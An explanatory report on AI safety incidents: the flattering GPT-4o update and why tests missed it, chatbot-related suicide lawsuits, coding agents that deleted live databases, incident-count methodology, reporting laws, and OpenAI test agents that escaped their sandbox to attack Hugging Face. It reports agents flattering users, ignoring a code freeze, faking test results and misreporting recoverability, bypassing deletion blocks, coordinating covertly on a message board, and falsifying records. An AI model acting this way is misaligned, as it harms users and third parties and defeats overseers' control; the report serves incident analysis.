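OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses.

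OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If users' ratings make up 30 percent of the total score, the results are:

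Candid: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

Flattering: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

Training now favors the flattering answer, even though the primary signal still scores the candid one higher. At a weight of 25 percent, the candid answer would still have won, 0.70 to 0.675, so a small change in the weight can reverse what the model learns. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Its early assessment was that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may together have made the model more flattering.

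The result was a mild case of misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims or methods that its developer did not intend.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

The results generally looked good in OpenAI's automated tests, which covered subjects such as math, coding and personality, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although the company also checked how its models answered questions about suicide and health. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

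The A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped make the model flattering, so a version that had learned to win approval was likely to pass. Users' liking for agreement therefore distorted both the training and a test of the result, much as one misunderstanding defeated two safeguards at Three Mile Island.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good scores. It released the update, and later said this was "the wrong call."

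OpenAI set aside a warning, as did the managers who let the shuttle fly after STS-112, but its testers' unease was a much vaguer warning than a gouge in a booster. Expert testers may often find a new version slightly off when nothing is seriously wrong, and OpenAI has not published how often that happens. Without that figure, it is hard to say how much weight the testers' unease deserved. OpenAI responded by promising to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over a model's behavior even when the measurements looked good.

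### The deaths and delusions alleged in lawsuits

One of the first reported suicides linked to a chatbot came more than a year before the update and involved a different company, Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character and that it had encouraged him to take his own life.

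In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, filed the first such suit against OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and become his "suicide coach," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Adam died on April 11, two weeks before the flattering update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death.

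In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut and then himself. Their estates allege that ChatGPT encouraged his paranoid delusions. The suit over Adams's death was the first to connect a chatbot with a homicide, according to Fortune (2025).

| Who died | When | Timing relative to the update | The lawsuits in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer | February 2024 | 14 months before; another company's chatbot | Settled in principle in January |
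| Adam Raine | April 2025 | Two weeks before | Pending in California |
| Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg | August 2025 | More than three months after the rollback | Pending in state and federal court |

Some of the lawsuits concern people who survived. Seven suits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 alleged harmful delusions as well as suicides, including in people with no earlier mental health problems. In July 2026 a man with bipolar disorder sued, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). Three more suits followed in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, said that one concerned a 15-year-old who had died after three months of conversations and the other two concerned people who had developed psychosis.

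OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It said in a November 2025 court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he started using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

By making more than 100 referrals, ChatGPT may have repeatedly done what a responsible person would do for someone already at great risk. Alternatively, the referrals may have been a safeguard that operated each time without preventing the death it was meant to prevent. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. If so, the referrals can't be counted as independent chances to prevent the death.

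No court has decided whether a chatbot caused Setzer's death. A federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead in May 2025, but Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and several others in January 2026. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders. The settlement filings contained no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Character.AI had already announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing legal and regulatory pressure among other problems (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). In December a buyer won the consumer platform at auction and is expected to keep it running.

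The cases against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered a dozen of them coordinated so that one court could handle their shared questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists eight of the cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced about two dozen suits by July, and that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court the number could reach 50 or more.

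### Whether the update was a precursor

The update was an incident, since OpenAI did not intend the flattery. It is harder to say whether it was a near miss, because nobody knows whether it seriously harmed anyone.

The order of events also makes it difficult to call the update a precursor. The foam strikes and the stuck valve at Davis-Besse came before the disasters they resembled, but Setzer and Raine died before the public had heard of the update. The rollback also returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, the model that the coordinated lawsuits are about. If the Raines are right, that model had already contributed to a death.

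The update seems to have been an unusually visible case of a tendency GPT-4o had before and after it. It could still have served as a warning, because by May 2 OpenAI had publicly explained how training on users' approval could make a model reinforce harmful emotions and how its own tests could miss this. Soelberg and Adams died three months later. If a court finds that ChatGPT's agreement with Soelberg's delusions helped cause those deaths, the April update will look like a precursor whose lesson OpenAI only partly applied. If OpenAI is right that its product did not cause such deaths, the update was not a precursor to them.

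Setzer's death may be the better candidate for a precursor. Six months before Raine died, Garcia's suit described a teenager's dependence on a chatbot. The products were different, but news of the danger she alleged, unlike the memos about the relief valve, had reached the whole industry.

Causation is harder to establish here than in an air crash. A chat log may record every word, which is more than a cockpit recorder captures, but it cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Counting deaths doesn't settle the question either. The global suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year, according to the World Health Organization. At that rate, a group of 500 million people would have about 45,000 suicides a year without chatbots. If chatbots raised that number by 1 percent, 450 more people would die each year, but the increase would be hard to detect in the total.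 Lawsuits also wouldn't show a 1 percent decrease caused by chatbots persuading people to seek help.

### Releasing one model to 500 million people

Airlines received the 737 MAX a few aircraft at a time, and the shuttle's first 113 missions, up to the loss of Columbia, were spread over more than two decades. Each flight was a separate risk, and engineers could in principle learn from one before the next. OpenAI, by contrast, tested its ChatGPT update on a small group and then released it to all other users in two days.

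Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a faulty update seriously harms one user in a million. A test on 100,000 people would have about a 90 percent chance of producing no cases. Releasing the same update to 500 million people would harm about 500. These people would experience the same failure at the same time, mostly without knowing about one another, rather than in separate accidents months apart.

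Releasing a model to all users at once also makes it easier to correct faults quickly, though mainly those that people notice quickly. OpenAI heard complaints from a huge number of users within days and replaced the model for all of them in about 24 hours, while Boeing was still working on its software when the second 737 MAX crashed. Users could spot absurd praise over a weekend, but not a dependence that takes three months to develop. A user who is becoming delusional may also be less likely than others to complain.

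### How often users are in distress and models agree with them

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, those shares come to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates do not measure how many of these people became distressed because of the chatbot. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare.

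In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford compared 11 models with people responding to similar requests for advice. The models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or harm to others. In experiments, participants who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. They also rated those answers more highly, the same bias that distorted OpenAI's thumbs-up signal.

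A 2025 study led by Joshua Au Yeung tested eight models on 16 scripted scenarios in which a user's beliefs grew steadily more delusional. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested help or otherwise tried to protect the user. Scripted tests can't show how often real users have such dangerous conversations. In January 2026, Anthropic reported an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models, which found that about 1 in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

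Newer models may do better. By OpenAI's own assessment in October 2025, an updated GPT-5 responded properly in 91 percent of a set of difficult conversations about self-harm, up from 77 percent for the version released that August. Even a 9 percent failure rate matters when more than a million people a week may be having such conversations. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. None of the studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

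These figures also leave out the conditional probability of disaster, which here is the chance that a sycophantic answer to someone in crisis ends in serious harm. Nobody could ethically run an experiment to measure that chance, but a slower release would allow a partial substitute. If OpenAI gave a new version to ten million users and kept another ten million on the old one, about 7,000 people in each group would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week. The two counts would rarely differ by more than about 240 by chance. If the new version raised the number by 10 percent, the difference would be around 700, and the company could detect it before releasing the model to everyone else.

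## AI coding agents that deleted data, and what incident counts show

An AI agent is a model that takes actions through software tools, with little or no human direction between steps. Coding agents write programs, run them and often manage the databases those programs use. When a coding agent deletes a database, the cause is much clearer than in the ChatGPT lawsuits, because a log usually records which command removed the data. It is harder to find out how often agents delete data.

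### Replit and the deleted database

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent, a practice called vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with it. He was delighted at first, but by July 18 he was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with invented data and false test results, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025).

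Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. According to SaaStr's account, he gave it eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept making changes. When some of its database queries came back empty, it ran commands that wiped the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run commands without authorization, panicked at the empty results and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval, Fortune (2025) reported. It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and wrote that it had destroyed months of work. It also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback function and recovered it.

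The agent's confession is poor evidence of why it deleted the data, because a language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The confession also contained at least two errors, since the project was days old, not months, and the data was recoverable. SaaStr wrote that the agent had "lied" about recovery, but also noted that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have guessed.

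The agent's permissions explain the deletion better. Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, according to Heise's *Artificial intelligence*, so an agent experimenting with the app could delete the live records. The freeze was only text in a conversation, with no software to enforce it, so it failed when the model didn't follow it.

The deletion was a near miss because the rollback worked and the app, although it contained real data, was a demonstration. The same deletion at a company with no backup of its customers' orders would have been an accident.

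Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on July 20 that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible." He promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. The company began giving each app separate databases for development and production, and confined the agent to the development one by default. It also made restoring data easier, gave the agent access to the documentation on backups, and started work on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

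Separating the databases was the most important change, because it protects live data even when the agent ignores its instructions. Replit's documentation says that when a user publishes an update that alters the live database, the software now also flags changes that could remove data and lets the user test the app on a copy first. A careless user can presumably still approve a bad change. Enforcing a code freeze was harder. Lemkin tried another freeze on July 20, and the agent broke it within seconds. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce one.

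### Later deletions by other companies' agents

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe several similar cases from the following winter.

| Agent | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Antigravity | Told to clear a cache, it ran a delete command on the user's whole D: drive | Lost years of photographs and client work, perhaps permanently |
| Amazon's Kiro | Deleted and rebuilt a computing environment inside Amazon's cloud business | A 13-hour outage |
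| Anthropic's Claude Code | Ran a command that removes all the cloud infrastructure a project has on record | Deleted a live database with two and a half years of students' work |
| OpenClaw, an open-source agent | Deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored several commands to stop | The user had to intervene |

The immediate causes differed. Antigravity's agent applied a reasonable command to the wrong folder. Alexey Grigorev, who owned the student database, wrote afterward that he had moved to a new computer without the file that listed his existing infrastructure. His agent built duplicates, and when he supplied the old file and asked it to clean up, it deleted the originals. Amazon's support staff recovered his data about a day later.

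The OpenClaw user was Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). She had told the agent to ask before acting. By her account, her inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to save space and lost the instruction.

Amazon denied that AI was to blame for its outage. It said that an employee's access settings were too broad and that the outage affected one service in one region. Amazon may be right, but overly broad access was also the main problem at Replit.

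Each of these agents had permission to delete something valuable, and no safeguard outside the model stopped it in time. Replit had fixed this for its own customers' databases. It had no authority over other companies' products, though other makers of coding agents could read about the case in the news. None of the four later cases happened on Replit, so they are not evidence that its fix failed.

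Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that misunderstood instructions may explain the worst deletions better than any hidden aim. Tighter permissions will usually stop a confused agent but are less reliable against one that looks for ways around them. In the same study, one agent was blocked from deleting files and found another way to delete them. Another used stored credentials to write directly to a production database, which nobody had asked it to do. Keeping a production database separate therefore protects it only if the agent cannot get the credentials.

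### How the Loss of Control Observatory finds its cases

On August 29, 2026, The Guardian reported a sharp rise in incidents of AI escaping users' control. The figures came from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs with funding from the British government's AI Security Institute. The observatory counted 306 incidents in July, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 since the start of the year, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reported that most of the incidents did no significant harm and that the researchers warned the figures gave only a partial picture.

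*Scheming in the wild* explains the method. Its subject is scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but it also counts behavior that is only covert or only misaligned. The first round covered October 12, 2025, to March 12, 2026, and worked like this:

1. A program collected 3,391,950 posts from X that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat.
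2. A cheap AI model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

The incidents varied widely in seriousness. About three-quarters received a 5, the lowest passing score, which allows for partial evidence or minor misbehavior. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

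To check the scoring, two people rated 52 posts. Claude agreed with their consensus slightly better than they agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). That supports the individual scores more than the total, because only about one in 200 of the posts Claude read was a credible incident. If Claude wrongly accepted two in every 1,000 irrelevant posts (an invented rate), it would accept about 367 by mistake over 183,420 posts, or 41 percent of the 895 incidents counted. At that rate, a random sample of 52 irrelevant posts would have a 90 percent chance of containing no such mistake.

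### Why the count can rise when behavior does not get worse

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, an increase of 4.9 times. One can break such a count into three parts:

incidents counted = agent runs × incidents per run × share of incidents that the observatory finds

If the number of runs doubled over those months, the share of incidents found rose by 75 percent and incidents per run rose by 40 percent, the count would rise by a factor of 2 × 1.75 × 1.4 = 4.9. It would rise by the same factor if people ran agents 4.9 times as often and nothing else changed. It would rise fivefold if people ran agents ten times as often, incidents per run fell by half and the share found stayed the same.

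The researchers compared this increase with two broader trends. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7 times and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3 times, so more talk about AI misbehavior is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But these comparisons can't rule out heavier use of agents. OpenClaw and several new models built for agent work came out during those five months, and people who used to ask a chatbot for advice may have started letting an agent run for hours. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of more use, more reporting and worse behavior.

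The near doubling from June to July 2026 has the same problem. If the incidents were independent, the increase is too large to be random variation, but a popular new agent or a news story that prompted people to post their own experiences could also have caused it.

Judging whether agents are becoming more or less likely to delete data requires a rate per exposure, such as deletions per run by an agent with permission to delete live data. If 100,000 such runs led to 20 deletions one year and a million runs led to 60 the next, the count would triple while the rate fell from 20 to 6 per 100,000. The rate would help someone decide whether to trust an agent with a database, but the count would be more useful for planning for the total damage.

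The companies that run agents could supply both numbers because they have the logs, which is how some incidents by OpenAI's own agents came to light. Automated monitoring would still miss some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38 percent of the incidents.

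### What the AI incident databases count

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and draws mostly on news reports. Judging by its entry numbers, it added 101 incidents from August to October 2025, 108 from November to January, 109 from February to April 2026, and 148 from May to July.

The latest jump partly reflects where the database's editor looked for incidents, and doesn't mean that AI caused a third more harm. The editor, Atherton, explains that reports of fake election videos led him to search Kosovo's local press for earlier incidents. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, and those 15 equal more than a third of the increase over the previous three months. The new entries also include older events, such as a wrongful arrest from 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

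Only 11 of the 148 are in the group covering AI agents and cybersecurity, although the observatory was finding far more than 11 every week. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the database held only a small fraction of the incidents they had identified. Reporters are more likely to write about a teenager's death than about an agent that changed its own permissions.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, has an automated monitor that searches the news. It lists about 18,100 incidents and hazards. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share is not a failure rate either, because it is measured against news stories about AI rather than exposures. The monitor also lists a news report about the observatory's July figures, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*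 (2026), as a single entry, although those figures cover more than 300 incidents.

The databases also differ in what they include. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database also accepts events that nearly caused harm. Sidhu and colleagues also list the unsolved problem of whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. For example, the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users could count as one incident or millions.

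### Whether many small accidents foretell a large one

News reports about rising incident counts often imply that a disaster is getting closer. The idea that small accidents occur in a fixed proportion to large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the insurer Travelers. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 minor injuries and one a major injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would reduce the deaths at the top in proportion.

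Fred Manuele, a safety consultant and one of Heinrich's main critics, could not find the original records behind the ratio and showed that Heinrich's description of them changed between editions. Applying the ratio to a workplace total is also logically flawed, because Heinrich was describing accidents of the same kind and a workplace total combines many kinds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that slips at a factory cause 300 minor injuries and an average of 0.02 deaths a year, while chemical leaks cause three minor injuries and 0.2 deaths. New flooring halves the number of slips. The managers would see minor injuries fall by almost half, from 303 to 153, but expected deaths would fall only from 0.22 to 0.21.

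Studies of real workplaces disagree about the ratio. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that in Finnish construction, the fatality rate tended to be higher in years with fewer ordinary accidents. Barnett and Wang (2000) found that American airlines with more nonfatal incidents did not have a higher risk of passenger deaths, and if anything had a lower one. Some airlines may have been better at reporting incidents. But Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that minor injuries helped predict deaths.

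Bellamy (2015) suggests a way to reconcile these results. In Dutch accident data, she found that minor accidents could reveal the causes of severe ones, but only within the same type of hazard. For example, studying falls from low ladders helps explain falls from high ones but is of little use for understanding explosions.

BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, is the best-known example of what can go wrong when managers confuse different kinds of hazard. In 2004 the refinery had the lowest injury rate in its history, about a third of the industry average, although three workers died there that year. On March 23, 2005, operators restarting a processing unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack, and the vapor exploded. The blast killed 15 people, most of whom were working in nearby trailers, and injured 180.

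The injury rate mostly measured things like slips and strains. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its refining processes were safe. Precursors to the explosion were better warnings, but the injury rate BP's managers watched did not include them. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery had released flammable vapor from the same kind of stack at least eight times between 1994 and 2004, and that the tower's liquid level had been abnormally high during most of its recent startups.

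The observatory's total also mixes hazards. It includes an assistant that invented the results of a trading test, an agent that gave itself permission to change files, and one that published malicious software packages. If the total doubled because agents made up more test results, readers would learn little about whether agents were getting better at evading restrictions. Separate counts for each kind of behavior would be more useful, as would a rating of how close each event came to serious harm, like the one the NRC calculates for nuclear plants.

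### What AI companies must report

Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now cover incidents involving the most capable AI models. The code is voluntary, but it sets out how companies can meet the EU AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
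|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published in July 2025; the Commission could enforce the underlying duty from August 2026 |
| Main trigger | Death, injury or catastrophic harm | The same | Death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment |
| Events that need not cause harm | Some deception of the developer by its own model | The same | Some serious cybersecurity breaches |
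| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the event |

According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to a much higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version adopts California's definition.

None of these rules covers near misses in general. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The EU code asks companies to include data on related near misses when they report a serious incident,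 so a regulator would learn about them only after the incident they might have helped to predict.

The Replit deletion would not have met any of these definitions. It injured nobody, Lemkin recovered his data, and the agent misled a customer instead of its developer. Replit also built its agent largely on other companies' models, and the rules mainly apply to model developers.

Sidhu and colleagues describe a dispute over whether companies should have to report every incident and near miss. Supporters argue that events that look minor alone can be serious in combination. The main objection is the burden on companies and on officials, who might have to read thousands of reports about trivial errors. Screening can reduce that burden, as it does at the NRC, but the NRC's screeners have a list of features known to matter, and nobody has an equally well-tested list for AI agents.

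### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation collects reports of near misses without relying on companies to report themselves. A warning from United's pilots might have prevented the crash of TWA Flight 514 in 1974, and after the crash the FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses.

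A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant can send NASA a report about anything that seemed unsafe. NASA's analysts may call the reporter with questions before removing identifying details. If they see a hazard, they alert the FAA and others who can correct it. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

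Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents and protects some employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. But the reports go to a state agency and cover the same narrow set of events. An engineer who sees an agent get around a block on deleting files has no neutral body to report it to, and no assurance that a report will reach engineers at other companies.

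Confidential reporting would not supply the missing rate. NASA cautions that reports to its system are voluntary, so their number gives only a minimum for how often a problem occurred. The system is useful because the reports describe how a mistake happened and what stopped it from getting worse. Lemkin's posts supplied much of that information about the Replit deletion, but only because he had a large audience and was willing to describe the failure in public.

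## OpenAI's agents and the warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents, which were not part of any product, were taking an internal test of hacking ability, and nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the most the models could do.

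In the seven weeks before the intrusion, OpenAI's staff saw parts of what led to it at least three times. These warnings only had to pass between teams at one company, unlike United's warning before the TWA crash of 1974.

### The test and the models

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a particular security flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, two models took part in the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with its normal safeguards. The other, a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, did most of the hacking. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

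Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet. But the agent could fetch software from an internal service that many agents shared, and that service could reach the internet. The agents got around their restrictions mainly by misusing this service, in some cases by exploiting flaws that its maker did not know about.

### What OpenAI's staff saw, and what they took it to mean

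| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who knew | What they took it to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents in training began leaving one another notes | Apparently nobody | |
| Late May | An agent used the notes, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI has not explained |
| June 27 | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network | On-call staff | Activity from the hacking test that did not require stopping it |
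| July 5 | The shared service had crashed, and agents had taken control of it | Incident responders and their leaders | A security breach of one service |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an AI agent | Everyone | A breach at another company that might have exposed OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Accounts on the shared service behaved oddly | OpenAI's security team | A problem with the hacking test, and a day later the source of the Hugging Face attack |

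OpenAI had not given these agents a way to communicate. The first note on the shared service came from an agent that needed a file it could not access. It wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board.

In May, about six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, agents also used other people's login tokens for the site, which they had found exposed on the public internet. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone noticed at the time.

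OpenAI's earliest known warning was the internal team's observation in late May. OpenAI has not identified the team or said whom the team told. Training continued, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the persistent research model began training on June 11. Messages from earlier models were still on the board, where the new model could find them.

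On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the shared service. A monitoring tool reported the network scanning a day later. The staff who investigated traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and to move through the network. They still advised that the test did not need to stop.

OpenAI has not published its staff's reasoning. Agents are supposed to hack in ExploitGym, so hacking may have looked like a sign that the test was working. The staff may also have seen many similar alerts that turned out to be harmless. But these agents were scanning OpenAI's own network instead of attacking their assigned software, and they were not supposed to be able to exchange messages. Of the three warnings, this one seems to have given OpenAI the best chance to prevent the intrusion, because the people who received it had most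 of the relevant facts two weeks in advance.

The agents then used the service so heavily that it crashed late on July 4. Responders found the administrator-level break-in the next day. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw that had let the agents take control, and reported it to the service's maker. Rebuilding the service erased the message board as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know the board existed, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier.

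The repair therefore addressed one flaw in one service and did not change the agents' behavior. The research model had trained while the message board and the forbidden internet access were available, and deleting the messages did not undo that training. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Early on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, an agent reached the internet through it again. Later that day, agents had a new message board running.

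OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on August 26, which differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's blog post summarizing the report, says they "should have."

### The intrusion and OpenAI's discovery of it

On July 10 an agent found a set of Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the message board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose private information, and hundreds of other agents stopped what they were doing to join in. By July 13, agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for its internal systems. They went from a foothold on one server to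 administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked the agents out. After Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had exposed any of its data.

Agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's own network. The company's security monitoring tool raised an alert shortly after noon UTC on July 19. Over the next few hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to that tool. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert.

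On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and warned the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also seen the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation. OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had broken into another company, and it learned this partly through the exchange that followed its warning. It announced its involvement on July 21.

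The agents took a limited amount of data, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The intrusion was an incident and arguably also a near miss, because agents with that much control could have done far more damage. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, raised the possibility of a similar attack on a bank or hospital.

### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

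OpenAI asked three outside researchers to examine the agents' behavior. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported these main numbers for the period up to July 13:

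- About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.
- About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.
- Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90 percent joined it.
- At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent of those examined, contained records that agents had falsified.

Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched ever used the message board. If the total was 30,000 (an invented figure), the share would be 4 percent. But nearly every agent that was on the board during the attack took part. An agent was therefore unlikely to attack another company in general, but very likely to do so once it was reading the other agents' messages. This makes the board a much more serious precursor than it must have looked in May, when agents were using it to ask for missing files.

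A few agents did refuse. One wrote in its reasoning that the hacking was "clearly unethical. We won't."

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. They also had a copy of the message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. However, they could not search OpenAI's systems or run the research model. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from the report, but the investigators could describe the terms of the arrangement and state whether anything important was missing.

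The scope was also narrow. The period they covered began on June 26, but almost all their data came from July 7 or later. They did not examine the messages in May, the break-in to OpenAI's own network, or how staff responded to the warnings. The only detailed account of those subjects is OpenAI's.

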